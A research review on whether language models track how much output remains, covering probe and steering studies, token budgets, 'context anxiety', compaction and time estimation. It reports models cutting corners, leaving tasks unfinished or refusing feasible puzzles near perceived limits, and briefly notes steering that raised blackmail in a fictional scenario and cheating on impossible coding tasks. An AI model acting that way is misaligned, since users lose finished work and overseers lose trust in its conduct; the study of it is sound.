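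| Method | Information used | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | The median remainder in the dataset | 70 |
| Countdown | The state at the end of the prompt and the number of tokens written | 44 |
| Running probe | The states at the current token | 37 |

The constant guess is a weak baseline because it ignores how much the model has already written. A countdown from the dataset's median length would be off by roughly 59 tokens, the typical distance between an answer's length and the median. Accounting for the tokens already written therefore removes about 11 tokens of error. Using the prompt removes about 15 more, and reading the model's states during the answer removes another 7.

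About half of the prompt probe's advantage over a constant guess may come from superficial cues, since a simple statistical model given only the prompt's length and words achieved about half the improvement. In a stricter check of the running probe, shuffling the correct remainders within each answer before training raised the error to 68 tokens. The running probe's success therefore depends on matching each state to its position, not only on distinguishing long answers from short ones.

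The running probe beat the constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and dataset tested. It beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 of them, roughly tied with it in two and did worse in five. In those five, reading the states during the answer gave no advantage over using the prompt and a count of tokens. One of them was Olmo-3-7B answering multiple-choice questions, where the probe's error was 134 tokens, compared with 127 for the countdown. The signal also appears in a larger model. For Qwen3-32B on grade-school maths, the running probe's error was 33 tokens, compared with 86 for a constant guess.

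The counting tasks suggest that a probe may be reading a number the model is about to write or has just written. Before Llama wrote anything, the prompt probe's error was 5 tokens when the model was about to count down and 30 when it was about to count up, even though the number in the prompt sets the length in both tasks. This is likely because a countdown from 250 begins with "250", so the state at the end of the prompt already has to contain that number, while counting up to 250 begins with "0". The running probe's errors differed even more, at 4 tokens for counting down and 34 for counting up. In a countdown, the number the model has just written gives the amount left.

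All these results apply only to answers that ended on their own, because T is unknown when the software stops an answer at the 1,024-token limit. The researchers excluded fewer than 1% of Llama's answers to grade-school problems but 31% to 37.5% of its answers to the long reasoning problems. The probes were therefore never tested on the longest answers, and the experiments don't show whether a model's states indicate that an answer will exceed the limit.

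### Uneven transfer between tasks

If the models had one general estimate of remaining output, we might expect a probe trained on one task to work on others. Merzouk and colleagues compared each transferred probe with the best constant guess for the new dataset. Probes trained on ordinary questions were more accurate than that guess in 29 of 44 cases, but probes trained on counting were more accurate in only 2 of 28, both of them transfers from counting up to counting down.

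Even the successful transfers were often weak. In Llama, a probe trained on long reasoning problems had an error of 100 tokens on the counting-up task, compared with 118 for a constant guess and 35 for a probe trained on that task. The same probe failed on grade-school maths, with an error of 108 tokens compared with 70 for a constant guess.

The researchers suggest that counting tasks give the probe a shortcut. The answer's length depends on a single number in the prompt, so the probe can succeed by using a direction that tracks this number but is unrelated to length in other tasks. Varied questions force the probe to find a more general signal. If this explanation is right, the model could still have a length signal shared across tasks that the counting probes missed, but the failed transfers between ordinary datasets suggest that much of what the probes read is specific to the task.

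### The jump at "Wait"

Unlike a countdown, the running probe's estimate can rise if the model changes course. Reasoning models often write "Wait" when they turn back to check or correct something. Merzouk and colleagues found 55 "Wait" tokens in 45 of Qwen3-4B's 1,287 answers to grade-school maths problems. The estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens at "Wait" but fell by 0.7 at other tokens in similar positions. No other token in these answers had a larger average rise.

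A rise in the estimate could mean that the internal state reflects the extra work ahead. But "Wait" usually appears well before the end of an answer, so the probe could also have learned to add about 70 tokens whenever the word appears. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison cannot separate these explanations, because the comparison tokens were all different words. One test would be to check whether the estimate rises more at a "Wait" before a long correction than at one before a short correction.

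The estimates were also poor in these answers. In one example, the estimate rose from 71 to 277 tokens at "Wait", but 802 tokens remained. All 55 cases came from the half of the answers in which the probe's errors were largest.

### A fraction completed is not a number left

Other researchers have looked for the fraction of the reasoning that a model has completed, p = t/T. Token 500 of 1,000 and token 5,000 of 10,000 both give p = 0.5, but 500 tokens remain in one case and 5,000 in the other. Converting a fraction into a remainder requires the elapsed output as well:

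r = t · (1 − p)/p

A small error in p, the fraction of the answer already written, can become a large error in the number of tokens left. At token 5,000, estimating p as 0.4 when it is 0.5 gives a remainder of 7,500 tokens instead of 5,000. Estimating p also requires less information about length than estimating the number of tokens left. A probe could detect whether the model is reading the problem, calculating or checking its result, and assign a typical fraction to each stage.

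Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, trained linear probes to predict this fraction in two reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1. They used only the final layer, and a small nonlinear network did no better. Smoothing the predictions over time produced a fairly steady progress bar. In one example, the bar dropped at token 665, as the model started solving the problem again with a different method. Across many answers, words such as "wait", "hmm" and "again" lowered the predicted progress, and "right", "so" and "okay" raised it. The drop at token 665 is consistent with a real change of plan, but the effects of individual words are ambiguous in the same way as the jump at "Wait".

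The researchers did not compare their probes with an estimate based only on the number of tokens written, but Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) did make this comparison in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*. They divided each reasoning text into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to identify the part from the state at a single token. Accuracy was around 30% in three small models, and at most 36%, compared with 10% by chance. The probes were usually off by only one or two parts. On texts of more than 16,000 tokens, which were not in the training data, the best accuracy was 25%.

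Dividing the number of tokens written by the average length of such texts gives a surprisingly good estimate of progress. For DeepScaleR-1.5B on maths benchmarks, this method was off by 18.5 percentage points and the best probe by 15.7. On texts of more than 16,000 tokens, both were off by about 32 points. The best probes for the two Qwen3 models were still clearly more accurate than this method on long texts, but that comparison included at most 40 texts per model. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues conclude that much of the signal may reflect token position and expected length.

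They also trained the models to write their own progress estimates while reasoning. The best version, based on Qwen3-4B, was off by an average of 16 percentage points. To measure how much of this error was unavoidable, they let the original model continue eight times from the same point. The progress values implied by the final lengths differed from their average by only 2.7 points. Random choices in the rest of the text therefore explain only a small part of the error, whereas they explain most of the error in Shi and colleagues' forecasts from the prompt.

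The number or fraction of tokens doesn't measure how much of the problem remains unsolved. In *DyCon* (2026), another language model judged where the correct answer first appeared in each reasoning text. The median was 33% of the way through for QwQ-32B and 43% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The text after that point was often redundant checking. *AlphaOne* (2025) defines progress as how much of the problem has been solved, but notes that nobody can measure this exactly.

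### Making answers shorter or longer

Steering experiments test whether the directions the probes found can affect length. Merzouk and colleagues added their running probe's direction to the states in layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B while the model solved grade-school maths problems. Over the range of strengths they report as usable, mean length rose steadily with strength from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without steering. The text remained fairly probable under the unsteered model. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were still correct.

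The effect was less orderly at other strengths and in other layers. Stronger positive steering in layer 24 made 58% of the answers run to the 1,024-token limit. Mild positive steering shortened answers in layer 8 but made two thirds of them run to the limit in layer 16. The researchers chose layer 24 and the range of strengths after seeing these results. Without a comparison with random directions, it is also unclear how specific the effect is. The opposite effects of positive and negative steering are only weak evidence of specificity, because any direction that makes the end marker less likely would lengthen answers when added and shorten them when subtracted.

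Eisenstadt and colleagues steered the models towards higher predicted progress, which made them stop thinking sooner. With a limit of 512 tokens, the larger model solved 100 of 420 competition problems instead of 36, mainly because it finished more answers in time. With 2,048 tokens, it solved 284 problems instead of 278, but its wrong answers increased from 2 to 12. At the same limit, the smaller model solved 102 problems instead of 112.

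They take the shorter reasoning as evidence that the models actively use the progress signal. However, they made the change in the final layer, after all the attention heads. If U is the matrix that turns a final state h into a score for each possible next token, and θ is the probe's direction, then apart from a final rescaling the new scores are

U(h + αθ) = Uh + α · Uθ

Because the last term is the same at every step, steering gives each token in the vocabulary a roughly fixed bonus or penalty. A penalty on "wait" or a bonus for the marker that ends the reasoning would make the reasoning shorter even if the model never uses its progress estimate.

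Researchers can also change the length of a model's output by steering along directions they derived without measuring progress. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) found one such direction by comparing examples of fast and slow thinking. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025), a direction derived from one long and one short chain of reasoning about a single problem could lengthen or shorten a model's reasoning on other problems. Output length depends on how a model works through a problem, so a change in length doesn't show that the direction encodes an estimate of how much output is left.

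### Whether the probes read length, difficulty or stage

A probe could predict remaining output without the model estimating it. Hard problems usually get longer answers, and phrases such as "the final answer is" usually come near the end. A linear probe can add up cues that the model stores separately. If one direction follows difficulty D and another follows the stage of the text S, the probe can learn

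r̂ = a · D − b · S

and this sum may exist only in the probe. The probes in Merzouk and colleagues' experiments had many cues to choose from, because in Llama they read more than 130,000 numbers per token.

Problem difficulty is a serious alternative explanation for successful length predictions made before the answer starts. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the model's state just before reasoning began to predict the number of reasoning tokens on competition maths problems. For a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the predictions correlated with the true lengths at 0.84. They conclude that the models plan the length in advance. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) also treats successful predictions from the prompt as evidence of planning, whereas Merzouk and colleagues deliberately avoid the term "planning".

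Sheng and colleagues gave a model problems at five difficulty levels, and its average state shifted further in nearly the same direction with each level. They built a steering direction from these shifts, using only the difficulty labels. Subtracting it shortened the reasoning and usually lowered accuracy, but hardly changed the length of the final answer. They think the direction represents a planned length, but it could equally represent difficulty, with longer reasoning as a consequence. Testing the length probe within each difficulty level would help decide between these explanations.

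Difficulty alone can't explain the running probe's estimates, since a problem's difficulty stays the same while the remainder falls. But difficulty combined with elapsed output, which probes can also read, gives a countdown. Even a perfect forecast from the prompt would be off by about 35 tokens on Llama's grade-school maths answers, and the running probe was off by 37. A system that estimated difficulty perfectly and counted tokens could do about as well, without any information about how a particular answer was developing. The running probe beats the countdown from the prompt probe, but this may only mean that the prompt probe estimated difficulty poorly.

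Merzouk and colleagues found that a probe on Qwen3-4B's starting vectors did much worse than one on all layers, so the current word alone isn't enough to estimate how much of the answer is left. It is harder to rule out that the probe uses the stage of the text. Errors fell through the middle of the network and levelled off in the upper third, and those layers also contain information about context, including whether the model is still calculating or already stating its result. Probes were also accurate on the counting tasks, which have no such stages, but the numbers in the text could have provided the answer.

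Difficulty and stage help to predict an answer's length, which is compatible with an internal estimate because any forecast relies on cues. The model has such an estimate if it combines the cues into one quantity that affects when it stops. Comparing repeated answers to the same prompt would test this better, because the difficulty is identical. At comparable stages, the estimate should be higher in the answers that turn out longer. Swapping only the part of the model's state that carries the estimate between a long and a short answer should then change how soon each one ends.

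### Neurons that track progress towards a goal

Some neurons in the frontal cortex also carry signals about future events. In one experiment, monkeys had to complete between one and four colour-discrimination trials to earn a reward. A bar on the screen brightened with each trial, in proportion to the monkey's progress through the series. Of 106 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, 33 fired progressively more or progressively less as the reward approached. The researchers also tested 18 of these neurons with the bar's brightness set at random, and the progressive change disappeared or no longer followed the series.

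The signal was monotonic, but it did not necessarily represent the number of trials left. The cue was equally bright on the first of two trials and the second of four, although one more trial followed in the first case and two in the second. The monkeys also had a visible progress bar, whereas a language model has to infer its progress from its own text. Reward expectation may matter more than progress. *Differential Encoding of Factors Influencing Predicted Reward Value* (Toda, Sugase-Miyamoto and colleagues, 2012) used a similar task to study how the size and proximity of a reward influence neurons in this region.

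*A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure* (El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues, 2024) provides a closer parallel to the progress probes. The researchers trained mice to visit four reward locations in a repeating order on a grid of nine positions, and changed the locations from task to task. In recordings from the medial frontal cortex of seven experienced mice, 74% of the neurons were tuned to relative progress towards the next reward, wherever it was. Some fired early on the way to the reward, some midway and others shortly before the mouse reached it.

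When the next reward was further away, the neurons' firing patterns stretched to cover the longer route. A neuron that fired halfway to a near goal also fired about halfway to a distant one, so its firing indicated the fraction of the route completed rather than the number of steps left. Simple increases or decreases in firing with elapsed time, distance, speed or acceleration did not explain the tuning. Eisenstadt and colleagues' probes predict a similar fraction, but a linear probe can't show whether a model also has units tuned to early, middle and late progress.

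The goals also differ. A mouse that has learned the reward locations can take nearly the shortest route, so the distance to the next reward is largely fixed. A model's answer has no fixed length until the model finishes it. The correct result would be a more natural equivalent of the reward than the end of the text, but reasoning models often reach it less than halfway through their output. El-Gaby and colleagues also found no explicit code for progress through the whole sequence of four rewards. If an answer consists of several steps, each with its own goal, the model's remaining output is more like progress through that whole sequence than progress toward the next reward.

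## How models respond to token budgets they are told about

A token budget is set outside the model, so the model has to read the limit in its input or infer it from other clues. Training under certain limits can also give a model habits that suit them, even if nobody ever stated those limits.

### Anthropic's two counters

Budgets matter most for agents, which are models that repeatedly write, call tools such as web search or a command line, and read the results. Anthropic tells its Claude models about limits in two ways, one automatic and one optional.

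Some models automatically receive the size of their context window with every request and a note on token usage after each tool call. In the example in Claude Platform Docs, the model has used 35,000 of 200,000 tokens and has 165,000 left. The note goes out of date as the model writes. If the model writes another 10,000 tokens before its next tool call, 155,000 remain, but the latest figure in its input is still 165,000. To track how many tokens remain, it has to estimate how much it has written since the last note and subtract that.

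A task budget is an optional token allowance for everything the model does in response to one user message, including its reasoning, tool calls and the results it reads. Anthropic's *Task budgets* explains that the model sees a countdown, which the software updates as the work goes on. In a worked example with a budget of 100,000 tokens, the model first writes 5,000 tokens, which leaves 95,000. It then reads 2,800 tokens of tool output and writes 4,000 more, which leaves 88,200. After another 1,200 tokens of tool output and a report of 6,000 tokens, 81,000 remain. The developer's program resends the conversation with every request, but the countdown subtracts each token only once.

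A task budget is advisory, so Claude may exceed it to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt. A separate setting limits the output of each request and cuts the text off at that limit. The smallest task budget Anthropic accepts is 20,000 tokens.

The documentation lists no model that has both mechanisms as of late 2026.

| Claude models | Automatic usage notes | Optional task budget |
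|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 | Yes | No |
| Sonnet 4.5 (being phased out) | Yes | Not listed |
| Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5; Sonnet 5.5; Haiku 5.5; Fable and Mythos 5 and 5.1 | No | Yes |
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Not listed | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 | Not listed | No |

Several of the newest models therefore receive no information about their limits unless a developer sets a task budget. Anthropic's documentation says the automatic notes spare a model from guessing, but gives no reason for withholding them from these newer models. The notes may have made some models stop work too early, but Anthropic kept them for Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, which came out after developers had reported this problem.

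The software that runs an agent can give similar information to any company's model. NVIDIA's agent software, NOOA, can show a live usage indicator. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an experimental mode in which the model keeps notes and can open a fresh context window.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and "context anxiety"

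Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions near the limit of its context window (Nolan 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). The model sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even though plenty of room remained. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety". It also found that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that its wrong estimates were very precise.

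Such errors are surprising in a model that receives exact figures. Outdated notes can't explain them, because an old note overstates how many tokens are left. This is only a guess, but the model may have given remembered numbers, as Shao and colleagues suspect models did when asked how long their context was.

Cognition fixed the problem by switching on a version of the model with a one-million-token window but never using more than 200,000 tokens. After 150,000 tokens, the standard window is 75% full, while the larger one is 15% full. The model stopped taking shortcuts and behaved normally again. The apparent limit, rather than the length of the context, seems to have caused the problem. This was one company's practical experience and not a controlled experiment, but changing the limit without changing the amount of text is the right way to separate these two explanations.

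Anthropic met the same problem when it used Sonnet 4.5 to build complete applications. Summarising the conversation so the agent could continue wasn't enough to stop it from finishing early. The engineers had to clear the context window and start a new agent with a written handover. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, so they dropped the resets.

### Giving up on the Tower of Hanoi

Igbinedion and colleagues studied context anxiety systematically in an ICML 2026 paper. Six models attempted 270 Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 2 to 12 disks. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The prompt did not mention a token limit, so any limit in a model's reasoning was one it had assumed. Another language model checked the reasoning for statements that the full answer would be too long or impractical to write out.

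The researchers called a failure "anxiety-driven" if the model gave up with such a complaint, and "capability-driven" if it tried but got the solution wrong.

| Model | Share of failures that were anxiety-driven |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5, which inspired the term, ranks near the bottom. Complaints about the length of a single answer may describe a different problem from rushing as a long session fills the context window.

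For the same model and number of disks, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when the reasoning contained a complaint. This doesn't show that complaining caused the failures. Part of the gap arises because announcing that it won't write out the solution counts as a complaint and also earns the model no credit. Correct answers with a complaint were also 54% longer, by about 2,300 tokens. The researchers attribute the extra length to perceived pressure, but a model could equally complain because its answer is getting long. On a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, accuracy was again lower when there was a complaint, but correct answers with complaints were shorter.

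Some of the complaints were probably justified. The researchers chose puzzles whose solutions should fit within each model's output limit, but they estimate that a move takes about 25 tokens in Claude models and 13 in the others. At that rate, the shortest solution with 12 disks, which has 4,095 moves, would take Claude about 102,000 tokens, and its limit was 64,000. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking would need about 53,000 of their 60,000 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 refused nearly all of the hardest puzzles. With 10 disks, the solution takes at most about 26,000 tokens, so refusals there are better evidence that the models misjudged the task.

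The detector, a panel of six language models, was also unreliable. Measured against three people's labels for 50 of the reasoning texts, it wrongly flagged 21% of those without a complaint and missed 20% of those with one. The people often disagreed with each other too.

Igbinedion and colleagues then tried to train the tendency away. They collected correct solutions, discarded any that contained a complaint, and fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on the reasoning in the rest. In one version, they trained the model only on even numbers of disks and tested it on odd ones.

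| Disks | Answers with a complaint, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% → 2% | 96.7% → 96.7% |
| 5 | 28% → 12% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| 7 | 63% → 34% | 3.3% → 6.7% |

The complaints roughly halved, so they don't reflect a fixed limit of the model, but accuracy barely improved. The gain at seven disks was one puzzle out of 30, so most of the answers that no longer contained a complaint were still wrong. Removing the complaints from the training data did work better than training on all correct solutions, which lowered accuracy at five disks to 46.7%.

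### Early summaries with the counter in view

Devoto and colleagues' experiments distinguish knowledge of the context limit from the response to it. They ran GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 as agents with limits from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. In one task, the models answered 90 questions about US federal finances by searching a large collection of documents. Each model could see how full its context was, replace any part of its history with a summary, and recover the original text later.

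The researchers instructed the models to consider summarising only once the context was 85% full, and most of them waited until about then. When the researchers removed this instruction, Kimi's median first summary moved from 84% to 29% of a 128,000-token limit, and DeepSeek's from 83% to 40% of a 256,000-token limit. Opus, which had almost never summarised, began summarising at a median of 16% of a 128,000-token limit. GPT's timing changed less.

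Devoto and colleagues also call this context anxiety. The models had a usage indicator, so missing information about how much room was left is an unlikely cause. They may have overestimated how much room the rest of the task would take, or training may have taught them to keep their context short. The researchers suggest as one cause that Kimi's developers penalised overly long runs during training.

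The models also responded differently to a warning near the limit. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, Opus mostly gave its final answer, while the other three mostly summarised and carried on. An accurate counter therefore doesn't determine how a model uses its remaining tokens.

### What compaction does to a limit

Compaction replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary, so the context window limits how much the model can consult at once rather than the length of the whole task. Suppose the software compacts a 200,000-token window whenever it is 80% full, and each summary takes 10,000 tokens. The model can process 160,000 tokens before the first compaction and 150,000 between later ones, so it can finish a million-token job with six compactions.

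Each time a conversation is compacted, the amount of text in the context window drops and then grows again, while the total amount of work keeps growing. An internal position signal can at best track how much text is in the window now, so the total processed since the task began has to come from outside the model. When Anthropic's servers compact the conversation, the task budget keeps counting from where it was. If a developer's program does the compacting, it has to report the remaining budget. For example, after removing messages that used 45,000 of 128,000 tokens, it must report 83,000, or the countdown restarts at 128,000.

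Compaction also makes it harder to judge whether a model that summarises early is making a mistake. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost little or no accuracy on a wide range of tasks when frequent compaction kept their contexts short. On three open models, generating a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. The paper recommends contexts that typically stay below 16,000 to 50,000 tokens. By this standard, Kimi's early summaries were sensibly timed, since they came at about 37,000 tokens (29% of 128,000).

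In Devoto and colleagues' experiments, summarising early lowered the scores of Kimi and DeepSeek. With limits of 128,000 tokens or more, they scored about 8 percentage points lower when they managed their own context than when the software compacted it at 80% full. GPT and Opus showed no comparable loss. At tight limits, control over the context could be a large advantage. With 32,000 tokens, GPT answered 56% of the questions correctly when it managed its own context and 21% when the software did. The benefit of compaction varies between models. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however large its compaction budget was, according to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*.

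One reason for such losses is that a summary can change what the model treats as settled. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) describes an agent trying to identify a school from several clues. It found a candidate that matched two clues and contradicted two others, and kept searching for 31 more actions. The researchers then had twelve models summarise the history up to that candidate and let the agent continue from each summary. With the summaries from ten of them, the agent mostly submitted a wrong answer after only 2 to 22 actions. The two quickest failures followed summaries that presented the candidate as the answer or explained away the conflicting clues. Here the agent stopped early because the task seemed finished, which an observer could easily mistake for context anxiety.

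### Learning to economise without a counter

A model can also adapt to a budget that it never sees as a number. In Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, small reasoning models had to solve several maths problems in a single answer with a fixed token limit, for example three problems in 5,120 tokens. If a model wrote too much about the first problem, the limit could cut it off before it solved the last. The reward for an answer to N problems was

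reward = a · (correct answers / N) + b · (1 if every answer is in the right format, otherwise 0)

where a and b are constant weights. Nothing in the formula penalises length. Training made answers with above-average reward more likely, so brevity paid off only when it left room for more correct solutions.

The researchers then tested the models on one problem at a time, with a generous limit of 32,768 tokens. On five maths benchmarks, the model with 4 billion weights used 16% to 32% fewer tokens than before, and its accuracy rose on all five, though sometimes only slightly. A smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, used 40% to 63% fewer tokens. Its accuracy fell on two of the five benchmarks, from 40.0% to 33.3% and from 91.4% to 87.6%, although Yang and colleagues describe it as maintained or improved.

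These savings suggest that the models learned a general habit of writing less. A model that tracked its remaining budget should have used the extra tokens when the limit became much looser. The larger model didn't simply memorise a short length, since it still wrote about 17,500 tokens per problem on the hardest benchmark.

The models also wrote less per problem when a prompt contained more problems. They did this even before the special training, but their accuracy dropped sharply. A model could infer from the number of problems in the prompt that it has less room for each. Yang and colleagues describe the trained models as having an "intrinsic awareness of concurrent task pressure", but they measured only the length and accuracy of the output. A model could shorten its reasoning in response to a long list of problems without representing any limit.

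### A "desperate" direction at 501,000 tokens

One published example shows what happens inside a model as it considers its token use. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions in the residual stream of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words. They had the model write short stories about characters with each emotion and averaged its internal states over the stories. The direction for emotion e is roughly

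v_e = (average state in stories about e) − (average state across all emotions)

They also removed directions along which the states vary in emotionally neutral text.

The example comes from a programming session with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The model wrote in its reasoning that it had reached 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient, although several tasks remained. At that point, activity along the "desperate" direction rose and activity along the "happy" direction fell. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model associates limits on its token budget with negative reactions by the assistant character. They stress that such directions don't imply that a model feels anything.

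A single example can show that this association occurs, but not how common or specific it is. The researchers ranked transcripts from more than 6,000 test scenarios by how active each emotion direction was, and took their short examples from the fifty highest. They didn't report how often the "desperate" direction becomes active when a model mentions its token use. The direction may also have responded to the urgent wording of the sentence rather than to the budget. And since the model had just written the number 501,000, the example doesn't show whether it was tracking its token use internally.

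In another experiment in the same paper, a user reported taking a dose of a painkiller, and only the number of milligrams changed between prompts. Activity along the "afraid" direction rose as the dose became dangerous. Researchers could adapt this experiment to token budgets by varying only the number of tokens used or the size of the budget.

Researchers would also need to test whether the "desperate" direction makes a model hurry. Sofroniew and colleagues showed that steering along it made an early version of Sonnet 4.5 more likely to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario, and increased cheating on impossible programming tasks. They did not steer the model while it was working under a token budget, so it is unknown whether the direction contributes to context anxiety.

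### The missing study of the remaining budget

No published study appears to have identified an internal representation of the remaining token budget. The closest work uses probes to predict other things. Probes of remaining output predict when a model will finish by itself, and *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) uses probes on a small DeepSeek reasoning model to predict whether its reasoning will eventually reach a conclusion. A model could contain both kinds of information without representing how many tokens it is still allowed to write.

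Finding such a code would be easiest between two updates of a counter. If the last note gave a remainder of B tokens and the model has since read and written k tokens, the true remainder is

r = B − k

If a probe's output stays at the stated budget as the model generates tokens, the probe has found only the number given in the prompt. If its output falls by one with each new token, the probe may be tracking the remaining budget, or it may be combining the stated budget with a separate position signal, in which case the probe performs the subtraction. Researchers would then have to change the model's internal state along the direction they found and check whether the model finishes earlier or later. They would also need to vary the budget independently of the task, because a model close to its limit is often also close to the end of its work.

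Claude 3.5 Haiku solves a similar problem when it breaks lines at a fixed width. It is an open question whether training with usage notes or task budgets produces a comparable mechanism. A model may not need one, because it can look up the latest printed figure when deciding whether to continue.

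## Why a count of tokens is not a sense of time

Even an exact count of tokens would not tell a model how long it has been working. "Time" here can mean the date, which software can print in the prompt; the seconds elapsed between two events, such as a request and its answer; or the number of tokens processed. The token count is the only one of these that a model can work out from any input, and it is a poor substitute for the other two.

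### Two hundred tokens in 4, 8 or 20 seconds

To convert tokens into seconds, a model needs information about how fast it is running. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives three plausible times for generating the same 200 tokens of code.

| Setup | Time for 200 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chip | 4 seconds | 50 |
| Company's server, reached over a network | 8 seconds | 25 |
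| Consumer graphics card with a compressed model | 20 seconds | 10 |

A model that assumed 25 tokens per second would estimate twice the true time in the first case, the correct time in the second, and less than half the true time in the third. Learning one typical speed in training would not solve the problem, because some companies offer the same model at different speeds.

Waiting can cause much larger errors. If a model writes n tokens at v seconds each and spends w seconds waiting for tools or users, the elapsed time is

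T = n · v + w

and the wait itself adds no tokens. Suppose an agent writes 200 tokens at 0.04 seconds each, including a command that runs some software tests. If the tests take two seconds, T is 10 seconds. If they take ten minutes, T is 608 seconds. The model receives the same input in both cases, unless the test report gives the duration. Users are just as unpredictable, since someone may think for minutes before typing one line or paste in a long document within a second.

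### The token-time hypothesis

In June 2025, *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* proposed the token-time hypothesis, which holds that language models treat tokens as units of time and infer elapsed time from the length of a text. The researchers focused on model-written text because a model writes at a steadier speed than a user types. They ran three experiments on open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

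In the first experiment, six models received 300 pairs of chatbot answers that differed greatly in length and had to pick the one that took longer to generate. Some prompts included token counts or timestamps, and some of the timestamps made the longer answer look faster.

| Cues in the prompt | Accuracy of four ordinary models | Accuracy of two reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% to 91% | 88% and 92% |
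| Token counts | 93% to 99.9% | 100% |
| Timestamps that match the lengths | 77% to 97% | 99% |
| Timestamps that contradict the lengths | 27% to 83% | 98% and 99% |
| Contradictory timestamps and token counts | 13% to 49% | 94% and 99% |

When there were no timestamps, the prompt stated that one model had produced both answers at a constant speed, so the models only had to judge which text was longer. The results show that the models have learned that longer texts take longer to write, but since they were comparing finished texts, this isn't evidence that a model keeps track of time as it writes.

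When token counts contradicted the timestamps, the four ordinary models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. They often relied on the length of the text, even though they could have answered directly from the printed start and end times.

In the second experiment, 2,017 questions came with an urgent plea for a quick answer. Answers became 10.6% shorter on common-sense questions, 8.4% shorter on grade-school maths and 5.5% shorter on difficult science questions, with little or no loss of accuracy. The researchers call this "temporal empathy", but they acknowledge a simpler explanation. Words such as "quick" and "brief" are close in meaning, so a request for a quick answer may produce a brief one without any estimate of seconds.

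The third experiment was a game in which four models had to find a bomb on a grid of 64 squares. Each token of reasoning used up a fixed part of a 300-second countdown, and the model saw the remaining seconds before every move. Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B wrote less per move as the countdown fell. Without a time limit, they wrote about the same amount per move throughout the game. Qwen2.5-72B, which wrote little from the start, hardly changed.

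This suggests that some models adapt to a printed clock, but the game did not test whether they could do so without one. On average, all four models wrote more per move with the bomb than in the version without a time limit. In the standard game, the share of responses mentioning that writing less would save time ranged from 0% for Qwen to 28% for a DeepSeek model.

### Estimating the duration of their own tasks

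Garikaparthi asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a short program or summarising a text, and then timed the models. Most tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take them longer. They were almost always right on random pairs, so Garikaparthi selected harder pairs, including 11 "counter-intuitive" ones in which the task labelled as more difficult took less time.

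| Model | Median ratio of estimate to actual time | Correlation with actual time | Correct on 11 counter-intuitive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 | 6 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 5 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o typically guessed durations several times too long, about what a person would need to do the work. The two open models tended to guess too short, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the actual times. When Garikaparthi raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high, its median overestimate fell from 7.8 times to 3.8 times the actual duration. Garikaparthi attributes this to the longer answers, which took more time and so happened to bring the actual durations closer to the model's human-scale guesses.

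GPT-5 may have judged duration by apparent difficulty, since it scored only 18% on the counter-intuitive pairs, but the evidence is weak. The two tasks differed by less than a second in four of the 11 pairs. Even if all four models had guessed at random, there was about a 12% chance that at least one would get two or fewer of the 11 right. The selection of pairs also ensures that a model judging by difficulty will fail, although simple rules of this kind worked well on random pairs.

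The models also recalled durations poorly. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19. In another test, GPT-5 worked as an agent on six programming jobs that took 41 to 75 seconds each. Its estimates afterwards ranged from about 30 seconds to half an hour. A model that counted its tokens correctly but assumed the wrong speed would be off by roughly the same factor each time. Waiting for tools would add some variation, but probably not this much.

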